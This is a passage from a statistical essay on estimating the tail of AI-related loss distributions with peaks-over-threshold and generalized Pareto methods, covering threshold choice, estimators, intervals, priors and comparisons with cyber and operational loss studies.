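With a heavy tail, the scale therefore grows as the threshold rises. If ξ = 1 and σ = $1 million at a threshold of $1 million, then σ = $10 million at a threshold of $10 million. The rate falls from 4 exceedances a year to 0.4.

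Statisticians call this property threshold stability. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2023) presents it as the reason analysts can keep the same GPD, suitably rescaled, as they extrapolate further into the tail. Analysts can also use this property to check the fit by refitting the data at higher thresholds. If ξ changes by more than random error would explain, the lower thresholds were too low.

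The check requires actual losses above each new threshold, because rescaling a fitted curve always gives consistent answers by algebra alone. In the invented record, only about two losses would exceed $10 million, which is too few to show whether ξ is still 1 there.

### Two alternatives

The older block maxima method divides the record into equal periods, usually years, and keeps only the largest loss from each. The analyst then fits the generalized extreme value distribution, which combines Fisher and Tippett's three shapes and has the same ξ as the GPD, to these maxima. For the invented record, this would mean fitting three parameters to five numbers and ignoring the other 15 losses, even though some might be larger than another year's maximum. Coles calls the method wasteful when other data on extremes are available. The two methods compare more closely when there is plenty of data. *On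 the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) finds that block maxima have lower random error in theory, and Bücher and Zhou conclude that neither method is best in general.

A pure power law is the special case of a GPD in which σ = ξu. It gives the chance that an exceedance passes x as (u/x)^α, where α = 1/ξ, so the analyst estimates only one parameter. The usual estimate of ξ, the Hill estimate, is the average of ln(x/u) over the exceedances. Danielsson points out that it is valid only for heavy tails and is sensitive to the choice of threshold. A GPD allows the curve to bend near the threshold before it straightens out, and it can also represent tails that are not heavy, but two parameters are harder to estimate than one from a short record.

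### A billion-dollar estimate from 20 losses

Suppose the fit to the invented record gives ξ = 1 and σ = $1 million. How often should we expect a loss above $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB 53? Such a loss has an excess of $999 million over the threshold, so the chance that an exceedance is this large is

$$\left(1+\frac{1 \times 999}{1}\right)^{-1}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

With four exceedances a year, the yearly rate of events above $1 billion is 4/1,000, or 0.004, so the return period is 250 years. In reverse, the return-level formula gives a severity of $1 billion for a 250-year period, which should contain 1,000 exceedances. The return period is finite even though the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

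Since σ equals ξu here, the GPD reduces to a pure power law with α = 1.

| Severity | Chance that an exceedance is larger | Yearly rate | Return period | Expected number in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 20 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 2 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 25 years | 0.2 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 250 years | 0.02 |

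As the last column shows, even if the fitted distribution were exactly right, fewer than one five-year record in five would contain a loss above $100 million, and only about one in fifty would contain one above $1 billion. The record can therefore be used to test only a small part of this curve.

We can also work out how large the worst of the 20 losses is likely to be. Each loss stays below x million dollars with probability 1 − 1/x, so all 20 do so with probability

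$$\left(1-\frac{1}{x}\right)^{20}$$

This equals one half when x is about 29, so the median largest loss is about $29 million. Half of all such records would have a maximum between about $15 million and $70 million. A $1 billion loss is about 34 times the median maximum.

Most of the information about ξ and σ comes from much smaller losses. Under this distribution, about ten of the 20 losses would be below $2 million and about 18 below $10 million. The estimate of 250 years therefore assumes that billion-dollar losses follow a curve fitted mainly to losses of a few million dollars. It also assumes that ξ is exactly 1, which 20 losses cannot establish.

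## Choosing the threshold

The 250-year estimate for a billion-dollar loss depends on setting the threshold at $1 million. Suppose the invented record also covers smaller losses. A threshold of $0.3 million then leaves 60 losses to fit, $1 million leaves 20 and $3 million leaves 7. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and finds none entirely satisfactory. Belzile and Davison explain that in most data, ordinary losses give way to tail behaviour gradually, so there is no "correct threshold".

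### Bias against random error

A low threshold includes losses that do not follow the shape of the tail. For example, small AI losses might be mostly refunds and legal fees, which vary much less than the damages from a fatal crash. The estimate of ξ is then biased because it partly reflects these small losses, and collecting more of them does not correct it. A high threshold excludes them but leaves so little data that the estimate depends heavily on chance.

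The table shows what an analyst might find at the three thresholds. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, and each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 7 losses, the interval is only a rough guide. The return periods use fitted scales of $0.42 million, $1 million and $3 million.

| Threshold | Losses above it | Estimate of ξ | Standard error | 95% interval for ξ | Return period of a $1 billion loss |
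|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | 60 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.27 to 1.13 | 3,300 years |
| $1 million | 20 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.12 to 1.88 | 250 years |
| $3 million | 7 | 1.4 | 0.91 | −0.38 to 3.18 | 58 years |

We can't choose a threshold from the intervals, because every value of ξ from 0.27 to 1.13 lies inside all three. The estimates may be three noisy measurements of the same ξ, in which case $0.3 million is the best threshold because it uses the most data. Or ξ may be higher among the larger losses, in which case the fit at $0.3 million is biased.

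Comparing intervals is a crude test, because the 7 largest losses are also among the 20, and the 20 among the 60. Belzile and Davison describe a method by Jennifer Wadsworth that accounts for this overlap. If the GPD holds above both thresholds, the variance of the difference between two estimates is roughly the difference between their variances. The rise from 0.7 to 1.0 therefore has a standard error of √(0.45² − 0.22²), or about 0.39, and the rise from 0.7 to 1.4 has one of about 0.88. Each rise is about 0.8 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

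A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose the true ξ is 1 and the smaller losses pull the estimate at the $0.3 million threshold down by 0.3 on average. Its typical total error is √(0.22² + 0.3²), or about 0.37, compared with 0.45 for the unbiased estimate from 20 losses. An analyst who cared only about ξ would choose the lower threshold. But the interval at $0.3 million doesn't account for the bias, and in the table the lower threshold makes a billion-dollar loss look 13 times rarer. Belzile and Davison warn that how well a model fits the available data has to be balanced against how well it extrapolates to much higher values.

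### Reading the threshold from a plot

The mean excess is the average amount by which losses above a threshold v exceed it. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, then for any v at or above u

$$e(v)=E(X-v\mid X>v)=\frac{\sigma+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi}$$

Above a suitable threshold, the average excess over v is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The analyst plots the average excess at many thresholds and looks for the threshold where the points begin to follow a line. A flat line suggests an exponential tail, while a slope of 1 suggests a heavy tail with ξ = 0.5.

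The formula fails when ξ is 1 or more because the true mean excess is then infinite, but the analyst can still draw the plot from a real sample and may not notice the problem. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, prove that the suitably scaled plot approaches a fixed line as data accumulate when ξ is below 1, but approaches a random curve when ξ is 1 or more, so two very large samples from the same distribution could give different curves. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015), which adds confidence bounds to the plot, also states that the mean must be finite. The analyst therefore needs to know that ξ is below 1 before using the plot, and two of the three estimates in the invented example are 1 or more.

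With only a few dozen losses, a single one can greatly change the slope of the mean excess plot. The largest of the 20 invented losses could plausibly be $29 million or $70 million. Using the higher figure raises the mean excess by about $2 million at a threshold of $1 million, and by about $20 million at a threshold of $10 million, where only two losses remain. The plot then slopes much more steeply, although the other 19 losses are the same. An automated version of the method fits a weighted line to the points and leaves out the ten largest observations, which would be half of this record, to keep the weights under control.

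A parameter stability plot relies on the GPD's threshold stability. The analyst plots the estimate of ξ from each candidate threshold v, with its interval, and chooses the lowest threshold above which the estimates look constant. For the scale, the analyst plots σ − ξv, which should also stay constant. Unlike the mean excess plot, this plot works when the mean is infinite.

Belzile and Davison turn common practice into a rule that selects the lowest threshold whose interval for ξ contains the estimates from all higher thresholds. In the invented example, the rule would reject $0.3 million, because the estimate of 1.4 from a higher threshold lies outside the interval from 0.27 to 1.13, and would select $1 million. But the rule treats the 1.4 as exact, although it comes from 7 losses and has a standard error of 0.91. Estimates from neighbouring thresholds also share most of their data, so they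 can look stable even where the GPD fits badly.

The Hill plot shows the Hill estimate of ξ against the number of losses included, and the analyst looks for a plateau. Because the estimate assumes a pure power law, it has a smaller random error than the GPD estimate. But adding the same legal fee to every loss changes the estimate, which is awkward for money losses.

Belzile and Davison note that the plateau is notoriously hard to find because the line wanders much like a random walk. With 20 losses, five consecutive points may look flat only because their estimates share most of their data. Even a long record leaves much room for judgement. Belzile and Davison compare methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Most of the methods designed for heavy tails rely on the Hill estimate, and they put the 100-year daily rainfall anywhere from 48 mm to 348 mm. Fits of the GPD gave 108 mm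 to 125 mm.

### Leaving the choice to a rule

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a popular rule in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the losses above it and finds the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative fractions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The rule selects the threshold with the smallest distance. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) explains why this should work. The distance is large when the threshold is too low, because the power law fits badly, and also when it is too high, because the sample is small.

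The rule always selects a threshold, because one can fit a power law to any data. Clauset and his colleagues therefore add a test in which the analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted power law and checks whether the real data lie further from the curve than the simulated data usually do. But *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) reports that the procedure can reject a power law even when the data came from one. When the sample is small, data from another distribution can also pass by chance.

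The selected thresholds also have problems. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows that even when data follow a power law exactly, so that the best choice would be to use every observation, the fraction the rule uses remains random however large the sample becomes. *Powerlaw* (2013), the paper for a software package that implements the method, notes that the distance is also insensitive to differences in the far tail. The Anderson–Darling distance is an alternative that gives the tail more weight, but it can discard so much data that too little remains for a good fit. With 20 losses, each one is 5% of the sample, so chance gaps between the data and the fitted distribution are large, and several thresholds may have distances close to the minimum.

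Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, weighed this rule against random error when they studied six years of power failures at a utility in the northeastern United States. They measured each event by its number of line outages. The distance was smallest at a threshold of 20 outages and almost as small at 16, but they chose 10, which left 558 events, because they wanted enough data to compare causes and seasons. Even so, only 29 of those events were mainly due to weather. The estimated α for these 29 was 0.5, against 1.3 for the whole record, so a threshold that suits the pooled events may not suit the weather events. An analyst who divides AI losses into fraud, accidents and lawsuits will face the same problem with far fewer than 558 events.

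Goodness-of-fit tests can also automate the choice. The analyst fits the GPD at each candidate threshold and tests whether the exceedances could have come from it. Bader, Yan and Zhang develop such a procedure in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016), mainly for studies of thousands of locations where nobody could inspect every plot. Running many tests produces false rejections, and the usual corrections assume the tests are independent, but these tests reuse the same losses. The greater problem for a short record is that a test on 20 losses will seldom reject anything, so not rejecting the GPD at $0.3 million is weak evidence that it holds there.

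Newer methods have not removed the disagreement. A 2025 method by Murphy, Tawn and Varty resamples the exceedances many times, refits the GPD each time and selects the threshold with the smallest average gap between observed and fitted quantiles. Another 2025 method, by Collings and colleagues, gives the largest quantiles more weight and so tends to select higher thresholds. Belzile and Davison found that, on the Padua rainfall data, the first method used 663 exceedances and the second used 332. A 2026 method fits a more flexible version of the GPD and looks for the point above which its density curve has the right shape. It returned a threshold of zero on the entire rainfall series.

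The review's closest example to a short loss record is 154 high levels of the River Nidd in Yorkshire. Depending on the method for choosing the threshold, the fit would use anywhere from 6 to 153 of them. For 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses, the range was 17 to 1,796.

Belzile and Davison's main comparison of GPD methods used 2,000 observations per sample, so an AI analyst with less data should expect larger errors than their simulations show. Even the highest threshold left about 40 exceedances, twice as many as the invented record has above $1 million. Each method estimated the value that one observation in a thousand exceeds, or about two per sample. When ξ was 1, the methods' typical errors were still roughly three to five times those of an "oracle" that used the true answer to pick the best threshold. Many methods chose the lowest threshold available. The review suggests a minimum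 of about 20 exceedances for any fit, which would rule out the $3 million threshold but leave the choice between the other two open.

### Cut-offs, round numbers and hindsight

Incident records often start at some minimum size because journalists, insurers or database editors ignore smaller losses. This reporting cut-off is a minimum for the threshold u, but u may need to be much higher for the GPD to fit.

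Setting u below a database's reporting cut-off badly distorts the estimate of ξ. Suppose losses follow an exact power law with ξ = 1, but the database includes only those above $1 million and the analyst sets u at $0.3 million. The Hill estimate, which is the average of log(loss/u), rises to about 2.2 because the losses between $0.3 million and $1 million that would have lowered the average are missing. A GPD matched to the median and the 90th percentile of the same losses gives a ξ of about 0.6. The same mistake therefore makes the tail look much too heavy by one method and much too light by the other. Real cut-offs are harder to spot because they are usually gradual and differ between sources. An analyst who combines court cases with news reports should find the size above which each source seems reasonably complete and use the higher of the two as the minimum for u.

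Press figures cluster at round numbers. If several losses are reported as "$1 million", a threshold of exactly $1 million excludes all of them, while one of $990,000 includes them all. A threshold between clusters is better, with each figure treated as a range, since "$5 million" might mean anything from $4.5 million to $5.5 million. Maximum likelihood can use such ranges directly. Rounding also distorts the automated tests. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, it changed how often the Bader procedure chose the lowest threshold by around 57 percentage points, because the software compared rounded data with unrounded simulated data.

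Some loss figures are only lower bounds, such as "more than $10 million" or the amount paid so far on an open claim. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni, 2025) develops an estimator for such data. The proof that it converges to the true tail index requires exact values for more than half of the extreme observations. AI claims may not meet that condition, since the largest lawsuits tend to stay open longest.

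A more serious danger is that the analyst can see the result at each threshold before choosing one. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits power laws to yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population. Fitting the top 47.8% of years gives a yearly extinction probability of about 0.01%, while fitting only the top 32 years gives about 9 in a trillion, which is about 14 million times lower. The author prefers the lower figure, arguing that the far tail matters most for extinction and that 32 points seem enough, but also admits to liking how low the probability falls.

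The higher threshold is defensible because the data bend downward above about 0.1% of world population and deaths cannot exceed 100%. But the worst years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points probably come from that one conflict. The post reports the alternatives, so readers can judge the choice and see that it changes the result by a factor of 14 million.

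For AI losses, the analyst should fix the candidate thresholds and the selection rule before calculating any return period, then publish the result for every candidate. Fixed-number rules, such as always using the largest 20 losses, are crude and do not check the fit, but nobody can adjust them to get a preferred answer. *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019) describes such rules as the fastest and most direct way to choose a threshold.

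### Carrying the choice into the interval

An interval calculated at one threshold treats that threshold as known. One remedy is to average over several, giving each a weight. If threshold j has weight w_j, estimate ξ_j and standard error s_j, the combined estimate is the weighted average of the ξ_j, and its variance is

$$\sum_j w_j\left[s_j^2+(\xi_j-\bar{\xi})^2\right]$$

where ξ̄ is the combined estimate. The first term is the random error within each fit and the second is the disagreement between fits. With equal weights, the three invented estimates average 1.03 with a standard error of about 0.66. The 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 2.34, compared with 0.12 to 1.88 for the $1 million threshold alone.

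The weights should reflect how well each threshold predicts losses. In a method by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, the analyst leaves out one observation at a time and checks how well the fit to the others predicts it. All the fits are tested on the same high losses, which makes the comparison fairer. Belzile and Davison found this kind of averaging competitive in all their scenarios, although the weights were often nearly equal even with 2,000 observations. With sixty losses, the weights would probably differ even less, so equal weights are a fair starting point. Averaging also assumes that at least one candidate threshold is adequate, because if all of them are too low, the average is biased as well.

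When yearly rates are averaged across thresholds, the least reliable fit can dominate the result. At the three thresholds, the estimated yearly rate of billion-dollar losses is about 0.0003, 0.004 and 0.017. The plain average is 0.0072, a return period of about 140 years, and 80% of it comes from the fit to 7 losses. Showing the full spread is more informative. To do this, the analyst repeatedly picks a threshold at random according to its weight, draws ξ and σ from the range of values compatible with that fit, and calculates the rate. The middle 95% of the results is an interval that includes uncertainty about both the threshold and the parameters.

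If a rule selects the threshold, the analyst can bootstrap the whole procedure. Each repetition draws a new record of the same length from the original losses, with replacement, then reapplies the rule, refits the GPD and recalculates the rate. The analyst does this perhaps several thousand times. Keeping the original threshold each time would leave out the uncertainty from choosing it. Plain resampling never produces a loss larger than the observed maximum, so some versions draw the losses above the threshold from the fitted GPD instead. This assumes the fit at that threshold is correct, so the analyst should repeat the exercise from each plausible threshold.

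A third approach models all losses at once, with one distribution below the threshold and a GPD above it, and estimates the threshold along with the other parameters. The final interval then automatically reflects uncertainty about the threshold, as Bader and colleagues note. But the distribution chosen for the small losses can unduly influence the threshold, and Belzile and Davison found that the data often contain little information about where the threshold should be. For AI incidents, small losses are also the ones news coverage is most likely to miss, so reporting habits could determine where the tail appears to begin.

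## Estimating a tail from few large losses

With the threshold fixed at $1 million, an analyst still has to estimate ξ and σ from 20 losses. Many different lists of losses would give the estimates used so far, ξ = 1 and σ = $1 million. In one such list, the largest losses are $58 million, $13.3 million, $8 million, $5.7 million and $4.4 million, and the smallest is $1.03 million. (The loss ranked j is 20/(j − 0.5) million dollars, except for the largest.) With individual losses, we can try different estimators, or change the list and refit the model.

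### Four estimators and how they fail

For excesses y₁ to y_k, maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ that maximize the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\xi,\sigma)=-k\ln\sigma-\left(1+\frac{1}{\xi}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The method allows ξ to be positive or negative, but it can fail in small samples. If ξ is negative enough, the log-likelihood rises without limit as the assumed maximum loss approaches the largest observed one. Software must then look for a separate, lower peak, and *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) warns that sometimes there isn't one. Heavy-tailed records are less prone to this problem because a peak exists when the standard deviation of the excesses is greater than their mean, as it is for these 20 losses. A more common problem is that the method tends to underestimate ξ.

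Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments instead. Let b₀ be the mean excess, and let b₁ be the average after multiplying each excess by the fraction of the other excesses that are larger. Then

$$\hat\xi=2-\frac{b_0}{b_0-2b_1}$$

Belzile and Davison say such estimators have good small-sample properties, but the estimators require ξ below 1. Since b₁ is never negative, the fraction is always at least 1, so the formula can never give more than 1 and an analyst who relied on it would never find an infinite mean. For the 20 losses, b₀ is $4.86 million and b₁ is $0.42 million, which gives an estimate of 0.79. Adding a $1 billion loss raises the estimate only to 0.98.

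The Hill estimate for the same list is 1.00. Its standard error is ξ/√k, or 0.22, about half that of maximum likelihood. This precision depends on the losses following a pure power law from the threshold upward. Suppose they follow a GPD with ξ = 1 and σ = $3 million. As the analyst collects more losses, the Hill estimate, which is the average of ln(x/u), then approaches 1.5 × ln 3, or about 1.65, instead of 1. At four exceedances a year, the true return period of a $1 billion loss would be 83 years, but the Hill fit would give 17.

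Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution for ξ and σ that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the posterior, an updated distribution. This avoids having to find the likelihood's peak and gives a range of values directly, but with few losses the prior can largely determine the answer.

### The standard error of ξ

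When k is large, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\xi)\approx\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The formula requires independent excesses that follow a GPD with ξ above −1/2. It also assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which Belzile and Davison caution may be a poor approximation in small samples. Because the analyst has to put the estimated ξ into the formula, an estimate that is too low also makes the calculated error too small.

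This formula gave the standard error of 0.45 for the 20 losses. With ξ = 1, reducing it to 0.1 would take 400 exceedances, or 100 years of data at four exceedances a year. It would take 225 if ξ were 0.5 and 625 if ξ were 1.5, so heavier tails need more data for the same precision.

A standard error of 0.45 matters because the return period is sensitive to ξ. If σ stays at $1 million, the return period of a $1 billion loss is about 62,600 years for ξ = 0.5, 250 years for ξ = 1 and 33 years for ξ = 1.5. The longest is about 1,900 times the shortest, even though 0.5 and 1.5 are each about 1.1 standard errors from the estimate.

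### Why σ and ξ must vary together

Holding σ fixed exaggerates this range. Raising ξ alone makes the curve predict more large losses than the record contains, and a smaller σ partly corrects this. With σ at $1 million, the curve predicts that one exceedance in ten will be above $5.3 million when ξ is 0.5, and above $21 million when ξ is 1.5. Two of the 20 losses, or one in ten, are above $10 million, so neither curve fits well.

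The estimates of ξ and σ are therefore negatively correlated. The large-sample formulas in *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) imply a correlation of −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), which is −0.5 when ξ is 1. An analyst who draws ξ and σ independently from their error ranges will produce many pairs that fit the data badly.

A profile likelihood handles the correlation by finding the best σ for each value of ξ and recording the log-likelihood of that pair:

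$$\ell_p(\xi)=\max_{\sigma}\,\ell(\xi,\sigma)$$

*Pareto models for risk management* (2019) recommends this approach because the analyst usually cares about the tail index and needs σ only to complete the model. The table shows the results for the 20 losses. The last column shows how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum.

| ξ | Return period of $1 billion, σ fixed at $1 million | Best σ for this ξ | Return period with that σ | Fall in log-likelihood |
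|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62,600 years | $1.42 million | 31,000 years | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 250 years | $1.00 million | 250 years | 0 |
| 1.5 | 33 years | $0.82 million | 37 years | 0.43 |

Adjusting σ cuts the ratio between the longest and shortest return periods from about 1,900 to about 840. The adjustment helps more at levels close to the data. When Belzile and Davison fitted the Padua rainfall totals at different thresholds, the maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ varied considerably, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant.

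A 95% profile interval contains every ξ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the 20 losses it runs from 0.38 to 2.30, whereas the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 0.12 to 1.88. The profile interval reaches higher because the log-likelihood falls more slowly above the estimate. The profile interval excludes light tails, but the return period of a $1 billion loss ranges from over 400,000 years at its lower end to about nine years at its upper end. Profiling the return period would give a range at least as wide.

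### How well the intervals perform

With simulated data, the analyst knows the true value and can check how often an interval contains it. In *Improved inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, Pires, Cysneiros and Cribari-Neto (2018) drew 10,000 samples from a GPD for each combination of ξ and sample size. The table gives their results for 25 exceedances. The typical error is the root mean squared error, and the coverage is the share of samples in which a 5% likelihood-ratio test did not reject the true ξ.

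| True ξ | Average estimate | Typical error | Standard error by the formula | Coverage of a 95% profile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 93.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 93.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 94.1% |

The estimates are about 0.09 too low on average, but this bias is small compared with the random error. It also shrinks faster than the random error as data accumulate, in proportion to 1/k rather than 1/√k, as Roodman (2018) notes in *Bias and size corrections in extreme value modeling*. With 55 exceedances and a true ξ of 1, the average estimate was 0.96 and the typical error was 0.28. Profile intervals for ξ are therefore reasonably reliable, though very wide, even with 25 losses, provided the losses follow a GPD.

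Intervals for the size of rare events are less reliable. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated 1,800 observations at a time, fitted a GPD to the largest 20, 40 or 60, and estimated the expected maximum of 9,000 observations. They first built intervals by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error. The upper limits were too low about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and they conclude that nobody should use such intervals for this purpose.

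Profile intervals were much better overall, but they tended to be too low, and the true value could exceed their upper limits more than twice as often as intended. A more elaborate correction to the likelihood widened the intervals by a factor of 1.75 to 2 with 20 exceedances, which was an overcorrection. These simulations used a ξ of −0.1, 0 or 0.1, so they don't show how large the errors would be at ξ = 1. They do show a consistent tendency to underestimate the largest events, which is the more dangerous error in a risk assessment.

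### What one very large loss does

The estimates depend heavily on the largest loss. The table shows maximum-likelihood fits to all 20 losses, to the 19 left without the $58 million loss, and to the original 20 plus a $1 billion loss. The record is five years long in each case, so the yearly rate of exceedances also changes slightly.

| List | ξ | σ | Return period of $1 billion | Return period from the Hill estimate |
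|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the $58 million loss | 0.54 | $1.12 million | 24,000 years | 980 years |
| Original 20 losses | 1.00 | $1.00 million | 250 years | 250 years |
| With a $1 billion loss added | 1.63 | $0.88 million | 24 years | 52 years |

Removing one of the 20 losses multiplies the estimated return period by nearly 100, and adding one divides it by about 10. The Hill estimate changes less because it has only one parameter, but it can still be inaccurate if the tail doesn't follow a power law. If the $58 million loss were a jury award that an appeal court might overturn, the court's decision would affect the estimate more than any plausible change to the ten smallest losses.

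In December 1999, rainfall in the Venezuelan state of Vargas caused landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison fitted a GPD to 142 heavy daily rainfalls recorded at the local airport before the disaster. They estimated the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% profile interval of 109 to 247 mm. On 15 December 1999 the airport recorded 410 mm. Including that day in the fit raised the estimates so much that a 50-year median above 410 mm could no longer be ruled out.

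The new fit is also biased, because people tend to commission an analysis just after a disaster. The record then ends with its largest value, which makes the tail look too heavy. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by treating the data as if collection had stopped at the first day above 282 mm. The corrected fit rejected a 50-year median above 410 mm, so the rainfall of 1999 was unusually large even for a 50-year maximum. An estimate of AI harm prompted by the first billion-dollar loss would need a similar correction.

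Some statisticians trim the largest losses or give them less weight. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, try this on 3,792 cyber losses because some of the biggest reported totals may never have become actual losses. Their estimates of the tail index and the insurance premiums they calculate still vary greatly with the estimator and the amount of trimming. Guesmia and colleagues note that such methods lose efficiency when the data are sound. For AI harm, trimming makes sense if a figure is doubtful, but trimming a well-documented loss merely because it is large would discard the best evidence about the tail.

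### Why the ordinary bootstrap can mislead

When the ordinary bootstrap draws a new list of 20 from the original losses, the chance that the list leaves out the $58 million loss altogether is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20}\right)^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Another 38% of lists contain it once, and 26% contain it twice or more. Lists without it usually give a much lower ξ than lists that repeat it. The spread of the estimates therefore depends largely on how often one loss is drawn, and is of little use for predicting what another five years of losses would look like.

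More data would eventually solve this problem for ξ. *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index* (Tang, Wang and Li, 2025) cites a proof that the bootstrap becomes accurate for many estimators of ξ as the number of tail observations grows. But when ξ is above 1/2, the variance is infinite, and the ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong interval for the average loss even with unlimited data.

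Tang and colleagues also tested 95% intervals for the Hill estimate, using roughly the largest 7 to 39 of 500 simulated observations. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap and the normal approximation contained the true ξ less than 95% of the time. Intervals from a parametric bootstrap, which draws new losses from the fitted tail instead of reusing the old ones, contained it close to 95% of the time. The parametric bootstrap also performed best in the study by Pires and colleagues. With 25 exceedances and a true ξ of 1, a 5% test based on it rejected the true value 5.04% of the time, compared with 6.54% for the ordinary profile test.

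The parametric bootstrap is therefore the better choice for 20 losses, although its intervals still take the GPD for granted.

### What a prior contributes

A prior can stabilize a fit by ruling out implausible values of ξ, such as 4, or a negative value that would put the maximum possible loss just above the largest one observed. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) fits yearly maxima using a Beta prior, which confines ξ to a finite range. The prior pulls estimates towards its middle, especially when data are limited. This reduces wild estimates, but a prior for AI losses that kept ξ below 1 would also rule out an infinite mean, regardless of the data.

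A rough calculation shows how strongly a prior can affect the estimate from 20 losses. Suppose the prior for ξ is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s₀, and the data give an estimate of 1 with standard error s. The posterior mean is approximately

$$\frac{m/s_0^2+1/s^2}{1/s_0^2+1/s^2}$$

With s₀ = 0.2 and s = 0.45, the prior has five times the weight of the data. From the same 20 losses, an analyst whose prior for ξ has a mean of 0.5 gets a posterior mean of 0.58 and, with the best σ for that value, a return period of about 8,700 years for a $1 billion loss. An analyst whose prior has a mean of 1.5 gets a posterior mean of 1.42 and a return period of about 47 years. Their 95% intervals for ξ are roughly 0.23 to 0.94 and 1.06 to 1.77, so the first would conclude that the mean loss is finite and the second that it is infinite. With 400 exceedances and the same estimate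 of ξ, their posterior means would be 0.90 and 1.10.

A vague prior avoids such a strong assumption, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in place and can still affect the estimate. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) reports simulations that fitted ξ as part of a larger model. With 100 observations, the prior still partly shaped the posterior for ξ, and nominal 95% intervals for a quantity that depends on ξ contained the true value only 86% of the time. With 500 observations, they contained it 98% of the time. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* covers both vague and informative priors and describes the accuracy of Bayesian forecasts of future peaks as only partially understood.

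If AI losses have tails similar to those of cyber or operational losses, published tail indices for those losses could supply an informative prior. The analyst should then report the return period under several priors, each with and without the AI data. If adding the 20 AI losses barely changes the return period, the estimate mainly reflects the cyber or operational losses used to set the prior.

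## Borrowing tail estimates from cyber and operational losses

An estimate of ξ from twenty AI losses is so uncertain that an analyst may want to take ξ, or at least a prior for it, from a hazard with thousands of recorded losses. Cyber and operational losses are the obvious candidates. Operational losses are those a company suffers from outside events or from failures of its processes, staff or systems. Banks have recorded them in detail, partly because capital rules required it, and data firms have compiled thousands of cyber losses from public sources. Most studies of these records report the tail index α, which is 1/ξ.

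### What the published fits found

In 2004 Marco Moscadelli analysed operational losses collected by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators. According to Chen and Wang, his estimates of α for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The data therefore did not rule out a finite mean for most of the lines.

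Eling and Wirfs (2019) extracted 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses. They fitted a version of peaks over threshold whose parameters vary with time and company characteristics, according to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022). Chen and Wang give the resulting α as 0.6 to 0.7.

Malavasi and colleagues found even heavier tails in records from Advisen, a US company that gathers reports of cyber incidents from news media, regulators and other public sources. Of more than 132,000 incidents between 2008 and 2020, only 3,792 had both a recorded dollar loss and the company details the study needed. The Hill estimates of α were below 0.5 for most types of incident and most industries.

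In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) compared 5,789 losses from Advisen with 2,123 cyber losses from SAS OpRisk, which covers publicly reported losses above $100,000. They estimated the tail index α with the Hill method and by regressing the logarithm of each loss's rank on the logarithm of its size. Most of the estimates implied an infinite mean.

Dacorogna and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, estimating a finite mean loss (α above 1) from cyber complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. The Gendarmerie registered 208,037 such complaints between July 2015 and April 2019, about 70% of them with no financial loss. The study concentrated on the 31,911 complaints with losses of at least €500, the level above which prosecutors can generally take a case. Its model describes small and large losses together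 and identifies the start of the tail automatically. The sample variance was so large that the true variance may be infinite.

| Study | Losses | α | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
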